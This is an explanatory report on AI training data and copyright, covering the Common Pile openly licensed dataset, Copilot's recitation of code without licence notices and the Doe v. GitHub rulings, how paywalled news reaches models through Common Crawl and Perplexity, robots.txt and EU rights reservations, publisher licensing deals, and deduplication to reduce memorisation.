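A developer can avoid much of the dispute over permission by training only on text that its owners have released. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of such text for *The Common Pile v0.1* from 30 sources, including Wikipedia and other wikis, the Stack Exchange forums, old books, government documents and open-source code. They accepted public-domain works and works under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. They therefore included CC BY-SA text but excluded text under Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations.

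The researchers spent much of their effort checking permissions, because people often republish other people's writing under licences they had no right to grant. They left out several collections for that reason. For web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for Creative Commons markers. A marker may refer only to a photograph on the page, so they checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand and kept those that had licensed all their content.

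They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The models were competitive with the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of mostly unlicensed text. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than both. Openly licensed text is therefore enough to train a useful model, though perhaps not one that competes with the best.

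Kandpal and colleagues say attribution requirements are relatively easy to meet when passing on the dataset itself, since each document can carry its source and licence, but that linking a model's output to the documents behind it is still an active area of research. Credit can also get lost when the data is prepared, as happened when their own filters removed licence statements along with page numbers and other repetitive text.

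A model trained this way may repeat more CC BY-SA text than one trained on the wider web. Open text is scarce, so the researchers trained on some sources several times, up to 16 times for the larger run. They removed near-duplicate documents beforehand, but repeated passes reintroduce the repetition that encourages memorisation. If a Comma model returned a Wikipedia paragraph without credit, its developers could show they had permission to copy the article for training, but whoever served that answer to the public would still have to provide the link.

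A developer who doesn't want to have to give credit must train on text that doesn't require it. KL3M, another open dataset, comes close to containing only such text. Its compilers rejected CC BY-SA text and were left with almost nothing but government documents. Kandpal and colleagues trained small models of identical design on KL3M and on their own data, and the KL3M model scored lower on every benchmark.

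## GitHub Copilot: open-source code reproduced without its licence notice

Programmers who publish open-source code give much the same permission as Wikipedia's editors. In November 2022, some of them went to court over Copilot, a subscription service that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub, which Microsoft owns and which hosts more open-source software than any other site, developed Copilot with OpenAI. Copilot runs on a version of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on billions of lines of public code, including GitHub's public repositories (project folders). The programmers, who are suing anonymously, say that Copilot sometimes repeats their code without their names or their licence terms.

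### What the MIT licence and the GPL require

The MIT licence, one of the most common open-source licences, lets anyone use, change and sell the code, provided that "all copies or substantial portions" of the software include the copyright notice and the licence text. Unlike CC BY-SA, which allows credit by link, it requires the notice itself.

The GNU General Public License (GPL) adds a share-alike rule, which programmers call copyleft. Anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code must offer the whole program under the GPL and make its source code available. These requirements do not apply to a company that uses the program only internally.

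Copilot might suggest a 30-line function from someone else's project, which the user then builds into a commercial app. If the project is under the MIT licence, the user should ship the author's notice with the app, unless 30 lines are too few to be a "substantial portion", a term the licence doesn't define. If the project is under the GPL, the user has no permission to distribute the app while keeping its source code secret. A court would be less likely to make the user publish the code than to order damages or a halt to distribution, either of which could be expensive.

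The user usually can't tell that a suggestion is copied or what licence applies, because it comes without the notice. Programmers put licence notices in a comment at the top of a file or in a separate file for the whole project. A model that has memorised a function continues from the user's first line to the function's second, so it doesn't reproduce a notice that came hundreds of lines earlier. Some notices were never in the training data. OpenAI trained the first published version of Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python files, which left out licences kept in separate text files.

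In October 2022, Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, posted an example in which a prompt of a few words led Copilot to reproduce a long matrix routine he had written. The output included neither his name nor the routine's licence, the LGPL, which is less restrictive than the GPL.

### How often Copilot recited code in 2021

Before the public launch, nearly 300 GitHub and Microsoft employees used Copilot in their daily work, and GitHub (2021) searched the Python suggestions they received for text from the training data. The search ignored spacing and counted brackets and punctuation marks as words. It kept a suggestion if at least 60 words in a row matched, which is about six lines of code. Code the user had already typed counted towards the 60. A GitHub engineer then sorted the matches by hand.

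| Stage | Suggestions left | Share of all suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All Python suggestions | 453,780 | 100% |
| At least 60 matching words | 473 | 0.10% |
| After removing near-repeats of the same suggestion | 185 | 0.04% |
| After removing repetitive sequences, standard lists and code that almost anyone would write the same way | 41 | 0.009% |

The 41 recitations came from 396 "user weeks", each of which is one person using Copilot on Python code in one calendar week. That is about one recitation per person every ten weeks, with a 95 per cent range of seven to 13 weeks. At that rate, a company with 1,000 such programmers would receive about 100 recitations a week.

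All 41 passages appeared in at least ten different files of public code, and 35 of them in more than a hundred, which agrees with the GPT-Neo finding that models mostly memorise repeated text. Most came up near the start of a file, when Copilot had little of the user's code as context. In one case it suggested starting an empty file with the text of the GPL, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. The model could therefore reproduce the licence, but nothing linked that text to the functions it covered.

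The study is five years old and describes an early model used by employees of the companies selling it. GitHub has since required a minimum amount of code in a file before Copilot makes suggestions, which would have prevented some of the recitations. The final count also depended on one person's view of which matches were too ordinary to count as quotations, though GitHub published the matched passages so others could sort them differently.

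In 2022 GitHub said that about 1 per cent of suggestions contained more than 150 characters that matched the training data. That is ten times the share that passed the 60-word search in 2021 and more than a hundred times the share that counted as recitation, so any quoted rate should be given with its definition. LiCoEval, a 2024 benchmark, tested 14 models for output too similar to existing open-source code to be a coincidence, and checked whether they gave the correct licence. Even for the best models, between 0.88 and 2.01 per cent of the output was that similar, and most models failed to give the correct licence, particularly for copyleft code.

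### The filter and code referencing

The 2021 study ended with a promise to show users where a matching suggestion came from. GitHub first offered a simpler feature, a setting introduced in 2022 that hides suggestions matching public code on GitHub. It checks each suggestion together with some of the code around it, about 150 characters in all. Davis said he had this setting on when Copilot produced his routine. One of Copilot's developers replied that the code was similar to Davis's but different, which would be enough to get past a filter that looks for close matches.

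In August 2023 GitHub began testing code referencing, which lets users keep a suggestion that matches existing code. When someone accepts a matching completion, the editor logs the matching code with links to the repositories where it appears and their licences, where GitHub can identify them. In Copilot's chat window, a notice under the answer links to any similar code.

Code referencing gives the programmer the information a licence notice would have given, but with gaps. GitHub searches only public repositories on its own site and updates the index every few months. A popular function may turn up in 50 repositories under four different licences, and the tool can't identify the original. The programmer has to work that out and copy the notice into the project by hand.

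### Suing over a missing notice

The programmers sued mainly under section 1202(b) of the US copyright statute, and did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement. The section, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, forbids people to remove or alter copyright management information, such as the author's name, the copyright notice and the terms of use, or to distribute works knowing that someone has removed that information without permission. Crusey (2025) writes in *Section 1202(b) and AI* that plaintiffs seldom used the section before the suits against AI developers.

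It has two attractions for open-source authors. Most courts do not require the owner to have registered the work, and few programmers register their code. A successful plaintiff can also claim between $2,500 and $25,000 per violation without proving any loss. The original complaint assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one unlawful suggestion, and that each suggestion broke the section in three ways:

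1,200,000 × 3 × $2,500 = $9 billion.

Judge Jon Tigar, in the federal district court for Northern California, dismissed most of the programmers' other claims in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. The dispute over section 1202(b) was then about how close a copy has to be. The complaint gave examples in which Copilot had reproduced the plaintiffs' code "essentially verbatim", with small differences. In June 2024 Tigar dismissed the claim because he read the section as covering only identical copies. The programmers had also alleged that Copilot would sometimes produce identical copies, and more often as the model grew. The GPT-Neo results support the allegation about model size, but according to a reader's summary of the order on LWN, a Linux news site, the judge found it too speculative.

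Other judges had disagreed about whether section 1202(b) contains an identity requirement. The question matters for AI because, under Tigar's reading, a model that copied code but renamed one variable would escape liability. On 27 September 2024 he allowed the programmers to appeal on this point before the rest of the case was over (Sinatra, 2024, *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*). The programmers argue in their *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025) that the section's text, context and purpose all count against an identity requirement. Trade groups for authors and publishers supported them. The defendants answered that identity was irrelevant because the section requires somebody to have actually removed something.

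### The Ninth Circuit's answer

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with the defendants on 16 September 2026. Judge Eric Miller's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller (2026)) holds that the programmers had alleged a substantial enough risk of injury to sue, but that the conduct they alleged did not break the law. Removing information means taking it out of an existing copy, and by the programmers' own account, Copilot writes new code that never had a notice.

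The ruling replaces the test of identity with a test of removal, and the two can give different results. Someone who photocopies a page with the author's name covered has removed the name, even if the copy is crooked. Someone who writes the page out from memory and leaves the name off may have infringed the copyright, but has removed nothing. Similarity still has some use as evidence. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) notes that, under the opinion, a close resemblance between two works can help to show that somebody removed the notice from a copy. (CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had filed a brief for the defendants.)

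Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomes the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had supported the defendants. The group worried that a narrow rule about deleting names would become a general duty to credit, with heavy damages for any program or person whose work resembled someone else's. That danger was real, given the $9 billion calculation. The drawback is that the same missing notice may be lawful or unlawful depending on how the tool works. If a coding assistant fetched a file from the web and pasted in one function without the header, that would look much more like removal than if the model reproduced the same function from its parameters.

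The programmers also tried to argue that the defendants had removed their notices earlier, while preparing or using the training data. The judges refused to consider this "input" theory because, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports, they thought the programmers had not given enough notice that they meant to pursue it. Other plaintiffs in the western states can therefore still raise it. It may be hard to prove for code, since Copilot has recited the GPL, which suggests that at least some licence text was still in the files it trained on.

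PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the ruling within a day, on 17 September, in a separate case where music publishers had brought a section 1202(b) claim over song lyrics. It says a hearing on both sides' motions was set for 21 October.

### The contract claims that remain

The appeal concerned only section 1202(b), so two breach-of-contract claims remain before Judge Tigar. In one, the programmers allege that all the defendants broke the terms of the open-source licences. The other is against GitHub alone. According to LWN's summary, OpenAI had argued that the programmers should have sued for copyright infringement instead, and Tigar held that they could choose which claim to bring.

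The licence claim fits the programmers' grievance better than the DMCA claim did, because it depends on whether the licence required a notice, not on whether anyone removed one. It will still be hard to prove. The programmers must show that the defendants agreed to the licences and that Copilot repeats enough code to trigger the notice requirement. They also gave their code away, so a financial loss is hard to identify, and contract law has no equivalent of the DMCA's statutory damages. Fair use could also matter, even though it is a defence to copyright infringement and not to breach of contract. Version 3 of the GPL acknowledges users' fair use rights, so a defendant could argue that fair copying never breaches it.

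### Bylines and OpenAI's text extraction

The news publishers suing OpenAI in New York claim that it stripped authors' names and copyright notices from their articles while preparing its training data, a kind of claim the Ninth Circuit left undecided. The alleged stripping easily fits the Ninth Circuit's reading of "remove", since a downloaded web page has a byline and the text OpenAI extracted from it may not. The publishers will find it harder to prove OpenAI's state of mind.

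Section 1202(b) requires a defendant accused of removing copyright management information to have done so intentionally, and to have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal an infringement. A defendant accused only of distributing the stripped work must have known that someone had removed the information without permission, and the same condition about infringement applies. Judge Park of the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, applied these two conditions in *Mango v. BuzzFeed* in 2020. BuzzFeed lost the case, in which it had published a freelance photographer's picture without crediting him.

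On 10 February 2026 the same court, the Second Circuit, reached the opposite result in *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc*. Other people had uploaded 337 of Elliot McGucken's photographs to Shutterstock, a stock-photo marketplace, which sold licences for 165 of them and took in $2,131.60. Shutterstock's software deletes the embedded data from every image it receives, including any photographer's name. The company admitted knowing this but said it deleted the data mainly to avoid viruses and the spread of personal information. McGucken offered no evidence against that explanation, so his claim over the deletion failed.

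OpenAI relies heavily on *McGucken*. Its September 2026 motion says that a raw web page consists of thousands of lines of code, with the author's name scattered among hidden fields and formatting instructions. Training on all of it would produce a model that writes web code, so OpenAI ran scripts to extract the main block of ordinary language from each page. On this account, any byline the scripts left out was a side effect. OpenAI adds that Congress considered a version of the section that covered "knowingly" removing the information but chose "intentionally" instead. It also cites a ruling of 26 August 2026 in which a California judge dismissed a similar claim against Meta, although Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that the artist may amend her complaint.

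According to PayAuthors, the publishers replied on 23 October that OpenAI's extraction tools were designed to strip copyright information. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it had used two public tools, Dragnet and Newspaper, to extract text for GPT-2, and The Intercept's complaint describes Dragnet as built to separate articles from footers and copyright notices, among other things. If a tool is built to remove copyright notices as clutter, their loss is harder to call accidental. The need for readable text also doesn't explain removing bylines, which are ordinary language. However, the Common Pile's compilers also lost licence statements when cleaning their data, even though they wanted to keep them.

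*McGucken* may also help OpenAI less than OpenAI argues in its motion. Shutterstock got its pictures from uploaders who claimed the right to sell them, so it had little reason to suspect that anyone objected. OpenAI took articles from web pages that named their publishers. The Second Circuit decided *McGucken* on a lack of evidence and did not hold that an automatic process can never be intentional.

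The remaining condition, a link to infringement, depends partly on the fair use ruling. OpenAI argues that if training is fair use, then removing a byline to make training possible cannot have helped an infringement, and the judge in *Kadrey* reasoned the same way. That argument fails if Judge Stein rejects fair use. The publishers also argue that a model trained on articles with their bylines would repeat the byline along with the text, so removing it hid the copying from users. OpenAI answers that the publishers' experts never tested this. Its own expert reviewed the 68 alleged copies that both sides had found in 108 million conversations and judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63.

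The publishers could test their theory at modest cost by training two small models on the same articles, one with bylines and one without, and counting how often each includes the author's name when it reproduces a passage. A positive result would show only that keeping bylines can preserve credit. The publishers would still have to prove that OpenAI had reason to know this when it wrote its scripts.

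## Paywalled news: how it reaches models, and what publishers' terms forbid

Open-source programmers and Wikipedia's editors let anyone copy their work on certain conditions, but a subscription newspaper lets people read its articles for a fee and forbids almost everything else. Subscriber articles still end up in training data and chatbots' answers by several routes, and the strength of a publisher's legal claim depends a good deal on which route.

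### Overlay paywalls and Common Crawl

Some publishers' servers withhold an article until a subscriber logs in. Others send the whole article to every visitor's browser, where the page covers it with a request to subscribe. This design, called an overlay paywall, lets search engines index the full article, which brings in readers. A program that archives what the server sends may therefore store the complete text, even if its operators did not intend to collect subscriber articles.

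Common Crawl, the non-profit whose archive many developers use for training, has stored web pages since 2008. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, put the archive at more than 9.5 petabytes. The archive covers only a small part of the web, but OpenAI drew 60 per cent of GPT-3's training mix from a filtered version of it. OpenAI accepts in its September filing in the news cases, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), that some of the archived pages it used contained news articles.

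On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic published Alex Reisner's investigation of the Common Crawl archive. According to PPC Land, a trade site, he found millions of articles that readers normally have to pay for, and named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies training on the archive. He also accused the Common Crawl foundation of misleading publishers who had asked it to delete their articles. He checked its claims against the archive and found that its search tool reported no captures for some news sites whose articles were still in the files.

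Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denies that the crawler goes behind paywalls, logs in to websites or evades restrictions, and says that it obeys robots.txt. He also says that the archive's file format doesn't allow pages to be deleted without breaking the files' integrity, so the foundation leaves a publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its search tools.

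Much of this denial is compatible with what Reisner found. A crawler can collect a subscriber article without logging in if the paywall is only an overlay on the page. In his account of deletion, Skrenta largely concedes the publishers' complaint, because the article stays in the old files, which developers download in bulk without using the search tool. He says the tool was never meant to confirm removals, but a publisher who used it to check would have been wrongly reassured. Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, told MediaPost that Common Crawl was failing to honour requests to remove content it had already taken.

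### Copies on other sites

A developer can also collect subscriber articles from other sites, even after filtering out the newspaper's web address. Newspapers sell articles to other publications and to news portals, which often show them free. Readers paste them into forums, and pirate sites repost them. Repetition makes a passage more likely to be memorised, as the GPT-Neo tests showed, so a model is most likely to repeat the articles that spread furthest outside the paywall.

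Research collections are another possible source. Researchers can obtain under licence The New York Times Annotated Corpus, which holds about 1.8 million of the newspaper's articles from 1987 to 2007. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI denies having fine-tuned GPT-3 on the corpus.

### A locked article in Perplexity's browser

Retrieval gives a model new text after training has finished. Perplexity's "answer engine" fetches pages from its own index or live from the web, and a language model writes an answer from them. CNN's *Complaint* (2026), filed in New York on 28 May, alleges that Perplexity copied more than 17,000 CNN works.

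In one example, CNN says that the assistant in Comet, Perplexity's web browser, gave a user without a subscription the full text of an analysis piece by Stephen Collinson, although the page said that a subscription was required. CNN doesn't say how the assistant got the text. It alleges more generally that Perplexity scrapes CNN's sites, sometimes with crawlers that hide their identity, and takes articles from other companies' indexes.

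As evidence of hidden crawlers, CNN's complaint cites "four independent investigators" who reported in August 2025 that Perplexity was evading websites' blocks. They published on the blog of Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers, and Perplexity disputed their findings. Perplexity's own documentation, which is less open to dispute, states that the crawler it sends out in response to a user's question "generally ignores robots.txt rules".

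Perplexity moved on 21 August to dismiss part of the case. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2026) argues that users, rather than Perplexity, make any infringing copies. In the United States, a person is directly liable only for copying that they set in motion, a requirement lawyers call volitional conduct. In 2008 the Second Circuit applied this rule to Cablevision, a cable company whose customers could record programmes on its servers, and held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. Perplexity says that sending a prompt is like pressing that button, since no employee acts after the user sends it.

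The comparison works best for the prompts in which CNN named the article it wanted. It is weaker for another example, in which the prompt mentioned neither CNN nor any headline, but the answer repeated parts of a CNN report on a chemical emergency in California. A Cablevision customer chose which programme to record, while this user chose only a subject and Perplexity's software chose the article. Perplexity replies that Cablevision also decided which channels to offer, but that decision is further from the act of copying than picking one article to answer one question.

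If the argument succeeds, CNN will have few other options. Under the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony*, a service is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced them to infringe or tailored the service to infringement. Perplexity says it did neither. The users would then be the infringers, and publishers are unlikely to sue millions of them.

Perplexity also argues that "CNN cannot copyright facts", and that CNN gives details for only seven articles, all found with prompts that CNN probably wrote for the lawsuit. CNN answers that only Perplexity has the records of what other users received. Those records could show how often Perplexity reproduces CNN's articles, as the ChatGPT logs did for ChatGPT in the OpenAI litigation.

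The motion leaves alone CNN's claim that Perplexity copied articles into its index, so that claim goes ahead whatever the judge decides about the answers. Its value is hard to predict, because US law awards fixed damages for each work infringed, and CNN's articles are spread over nine registrations. If each article counts as a work, the minimum is

17,000 × $750 = $12.75 million.

If a court treated each registration as a single work, CNN could claim at most $270,000 for ordinary infringement, or $30,000 for each of the nine registrations.

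### What the terms forbid, and whom they bind

CNN's terms of use let readers download material "for your personal use only". Readers may not publish, transmit, create derivative works from or "in any way exploit" any part of it. Anyone with permission to copy must keep the author's name and the copyright notice. The passages CNN quotes in its complaint do not mention AI, whereas the *New York Times* has expressly prohibited using its articles to train AI systems since August 2023.

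A chatbot that repeats a CNN article to its users does several things on this list. However, CNN's ban on redistribution and commercial use begins with the words "Except as otherwise expressly permitted under copyright law". A developer whose copying was fair use could therefore argue that the ban never applied.

A crawler doesn't click "accept" as a subscriber does, and courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a site only links to at the foot of the page, since a visitor may never have seen them. But terms can bind a visitor who knows about them, even without a click. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit held a company to a website's terms because it had returned for data every day while fully aware of them.

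CNN could say the same of Perplexity from 10 December 2025 at the latest, when CNN sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop using its content. CNN says Perplexity never replied. The argument would not work against a developer who got the same articles from Common Crawl, because that developer may never have visited CNN's site.

Federal law may block the contract claim even if the crawler's operator agreed to the publisher's terms. Section 301 of the US Copyright Act displaces state-law claims, including those for breach of contract, if they concern the kind of work that copyright covers and assert rights equivalent to copyright. A claim survives if it contains an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

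Courts disagree on whether copyright law overrides a contract term that forbids copying. The Seventh Circuit held in 1996 that such contracts generally survive, because copyright binds everybody and a contract binds only the people who made it. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court ruled that this was in substance a copyright claim. The ruling is not binding precedent, but it came from the court that hears appeals from the New York judges handling the publishers' cases. In the Copilot case in California, by contrast, the programmers' contract claims have not been dismissed.

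A newspaper most needs its terms of use when its copyright claim has failed because the copying was fair use. But that is also when a judge has most reason to think the newspaper is using a contract to recover a right that Congress withheld. In its complaint against Perplexity, CNN cites its terms as proof that Perplexity knew it had no permission, but doesn't claim breach of contract.

Any US court would probably enforce some promises, such as a promise to pay for access. A publisher that caught a developer collecting articles through a paid account could therefore point to an actual agreement, and perhaps to a breach that involved more than copying.

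### Robots.txt and paywalls as barriers

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute also prohibits circumventing a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a protected work. The claim appeals to publishers because it carries its own damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. It also concerns the circumvention itself, so a defendant can't easily defeat it by showing that its later use of the text was fair.

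Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag, CNET and Mashable, brought such a claim against OpenAI. It alleged that OpenAI's crawler had copied its sites despite instructions in their robots.txt files not to do so. Judge Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. His *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) compares robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to a lawn. By Ziff Davis's own account, a crawler could ignore the file and load the page without supplying or overcoming anything.

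Separately, he reasoned that circumventing a measure requires an active step that disables it, like decrypting a file or hacking into a computer, and that OpenAI had at most disregarded an instruction. He distinguished a 2007 Pennsylvania case in which robots.txt did work as a barrier, because the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, refused to show users any page that the file excluded.

Ziff Davis publishes most of its articles for free, so the ruling did not concern paywalls, but the statute's test can be applied to them. A measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A server that withholds an article until a subscriber logs in easily meets this test, because the password is information the subscriber must apply to reach the article.

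Overlay paywalls are a harder case. A publisher can argue that the overlay normally stops non-subscribers from reading, and that the statute requires a measure to control access "effectively", not perfectly. A developer can reply that the publisher's server sent the text before the overlay appeared. Stein's second reason supports the developer, because a crawler that stores what it receives has arguably disabled nothing. On this reading the developer's position seems stronger, although no ruling in the publishers' cases has tested it. Many publishers also let everyone read a few articles free each month, and text collected within that allowance was not behind a barrier.

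Getting past a paywall may not support a circumvention claim, even if the paywall does control access. In 2004 a federal judge in New York held that a password system controlled access, but that a company did not circumvent it when it used someone else's valid password without permission.

Courts are more receptive where a site blocks automated visitors. Reddit alleges that scrapers got round Google's defences to take its users' posts from search results, and that Perplexity obtained the posts through those scrapers. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reported in January Perplexity's argument that Reddit had identified no protective measure of the kind the law covers and that buying scraped data is not an offence. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported on 3 August that the case could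 go ahead, though that ruling does not decide whether the allegations are true.

### OpenAI's implied-licence argument

Browse, the feature through which ChatGPT reads the web, gets a list of results with short extracts from Microsoft's Bing, requests only the pages that look useful, and passes a limited excerpt of each to the model. In its defence, OpenAI says that users never see these excerpts and that the model limits how many words of its answer may come from any one source. It also says that in more than 96 per cent of the instances the publishers complain of, Browse received only Bing's extract and never requested the article.

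OpenAI argues that Browse makes fair use of the articles because it extracts facts from them. If that defence fails, it argues that the publishers gave permission by their conduct. OpenAI announced the name of Browse's crawler and told websites how to block it through robots.txt. It says the publishers knew this and did nothing for months, and that the *Times* waited nearly a year. OpenAI says it could infer consent for any page it copied before a publisher blocked the crawler.

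Search engines have won with this argument. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a court in Nevada found that a website owner had impliedly licensed Google to store copies of his pages, because he knew how to prevent it and chose not to. But he had set up his site to get Google to copy it so that he could sue, so his conduct is a poor guide to what newspapers intend.

In 2013, a New York judge rejected a similar defence from Meltwater, a news-monitoring company sued by the Associated Press. She reasoned that robots.txt either admits all crawlers or blocks them all, so a publisher's choice not to block them could not show which uses it accepted. OpenAI answers that it runs separately named crawlers for separate purposes, so a publisher can admit one and block another.

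According to PayAuthors, the publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" regime, and that they did object, through their terms of use, by blocking crawlers and by suing. Their terms have more force here than in a contract claim, because a notice that OpenAI never accepted can still show that the publisher did not consent, and an implied licence depends on consent. The implied-licence argument also suits subscriber articles poorly, since a request for payment is hard to read as permission to copy for free.

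OpenAI's two uses of robots.txt are consistent in law, because the file can grant or refuse permission without blocking access. In practice, they disadvantage publishers. A publisher risks giving consent if it leaves the file unchanged. If it changes the file, it can still sue for copyright infringement but gains no claim for circumvention.

Retrieval also worries publishers because readers who have the answer may not visit the source. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* that, according to newly unsealed filings, Microsoft recorded click-through rates to *Times* and *Daily News* sites 83 to 93 per cent lower from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search. OpenAI's economist found no fall in visits among people who took up ChatGPT. Both findings can be true, because click-through rates are measured after someone asks a chatbot a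 question, and many of those questions might never have led to a newspaper.

### Did OpenAI bypass paywalls?

The same filings, unsealed on 17 September 2026, contain an accusation that OpenAI bypassed publishers' paywalls. The headline of Davies and Guaglione's article quotes the view that such a violation "eviscerates" the fair use defence.

OpenAI denied the accusation on 23 October. According to PayAuthors' account of OpenAI's brief, the company says that it did not bypass paywalls, that its Common Crawl data was subject to Common Crawl's own robots.txt policy, and that it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains.

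The denial could be accurate even if OpenAI trained on subscriber articles. Common Crawl could have collected an article from an overlay page, and OpenAI would have bypassed nothing by downloading the archive. A domain blocklist applied before training would remove that copy, but not a copy on a news portal or a forum. The records of OpenAI's own crawlers would be better evidence, since the company says it also built new datasets from a wide variety of websites.

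"Eviscerates" probably overstates the effect of a proven violation. The *Bartz* judge considered training separately from Anthropic's pirated library. A court that did the same could hold OpenAI liable for how it obtained certain articles and still accept the training as fair use. The judge in *Kadrey*, also in California, treated Meta's use of pirate libraries as relevant to fair use but not decisive.

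### Reserving rights in the European Union

European publishers have a clearer way to refuse, because they can reserve their rights against commercial text and data mining. The mining exception requires lawful access, so a developer without a subscription cannot use it for an article that the server withholds, whether or not the publisher has reserved its rights. The reservation matters much more for free articles, and probably for those hidden only by an overlay.

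The preamble to the 2019 directive mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions as possible places for a reservation of rights. A reservation for online text must be machine-readable, but the preamble does not settle whether an ordinary English or German sentence in those terms qualifies.

In 2021 LAION, a Hamburg non-profit that compiles datasets for training image generators, downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website, although the agency's terms prohibited automated downloading. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the exception for scientific research, from which copyright owners cannot opt out. The court added, without having to decide the point, that a reservation of rights in plain language might well be machine-readable, since AI systems can now understand one.

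The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 but took a stricter view of the reservation. It held that the general mining exception also covered the download, because Kneschke had not shown that software available in 2021 could read and act on such a sentence. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

If the test is the technology available at the time of crawling, the same wording could be invalid against a crawler in 2021 and valid against one in 2026. That is awkward for developers who still train on old collections and for publishers, who would have to prove what software could do in a given year. An entry in robots.txt avoids this problem but can be too narrow. In October 2024, an Amsterdam court found that Dutch news publishers had not reserved their rights against a news-monitoring company because their robots.txt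 files named only certain AI crawlers, not that company's.

The EU's copyright directive overrides contract terms that would stop research organisations from mining text they can lawfully read, but it has no such rule for companies. A newspaper's subscription terms may therefore forbid a commercial subscriber to mine its articles.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on paywalls than the directive does. Developers who sign its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt and to respect any technical restriction that a subscription model or paywall imposes. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act.

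### What licensing deals let a chatbot show

Publishers can also license their articles to AI companies. Under OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Axel Springer, the owner of *Bild* and *Politico*, ChatGPT may summarise selected articles, including some normally reserved for subscribers, with credit and a link to the full text. The *Financial Times* agreed in 2024 to let ChatGPT show summaries, quotations and links. News Corp's 2024 deal lets OpenAI display content from the *Wall Street Journal* and its other papers in answers to questions, and the *Journal* reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The *New York Times*, while suing OpenAI, licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 for training and for showing summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa.

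Most licensing agreements between publishers and AI developers are confidential, so the public knows them only through announcements. The announcements mostly describe summaries, quotations and links, with little sign that a chatbot may give readers an entire article. That limit makes sense for a newspaper, which would otherwise be selling a substitute for its own subscription. A licensed developer whose model repeats a whole article from memory has therefore probably exceeded its licence, even if it paid to train on that article.

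Perplexity shares revenue with publishers including Fortune, Time, Le Monde, Der Spiegel and the *Los Angeles Times* (Fortune, 2025). Its Comet Plus subscription gives users of its browser access to participating publishers' content and shares the income with them. CNN nearly joined under a preliminary term sheet, effective from 1 October 2025, in which Perplexity would have paid for access to CNN's subscriber articles. The two companies ended the agreement on 24 November, and CNN says they disagreed over, among other things, limits on how Perplexity could use CNN's content in its answers.

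Contractual word limits are easier to enforce on fetched text than on memorised text, because software that has just fetched an article can count how many of its words appear in the answer. When a model reproduces an article from its parameters, the developer can enforce the limit only by training the model not to repeat the text or by checking its answers before users see them.

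## Two attempts at prevention: OpenAI's safeguards and the Apertus model

In its September 2026 motion in the book authors' case, OpenAI told the New York court that it removes duplicates from the training data and adjusts the training procedure to keep its models from memorising text. It also said that it trains the models to refuse requests to reproduce it and filters their output. A Swiss team released the Apertus model in September 2025. Anyone can download Apertus and run it without a filter, so the team needed safeguards that act before or during training.

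### Removing duplicates

Models mostly memorise repeated text, so the obvious remedy is to delete the repeats from the training data. In 2022 experiments, which *Merlin* (2026) summarises, Katherine Lee and colleagues reduced verbatim memorisation about tenfold by removing repeated passages. Exact duplicates made up 6.7 per cent of C4, a filtered copy of Common Crawl, and 18.6 per cent of RealNews, a collection of news articles.

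Deleting exact repeats does not remove copies with a new headline or a few changed words. *Merlin* also cites a 2024 study in which such near-duplicates added about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact ones. If a dataset holds 40 identical copies of an article and 60 slightly altered ones, they have the effect of 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 88 exact copies. Deleting the exact repeats leaves the equivalent of 1 + 48 = 49, so the effect falls by less than half.

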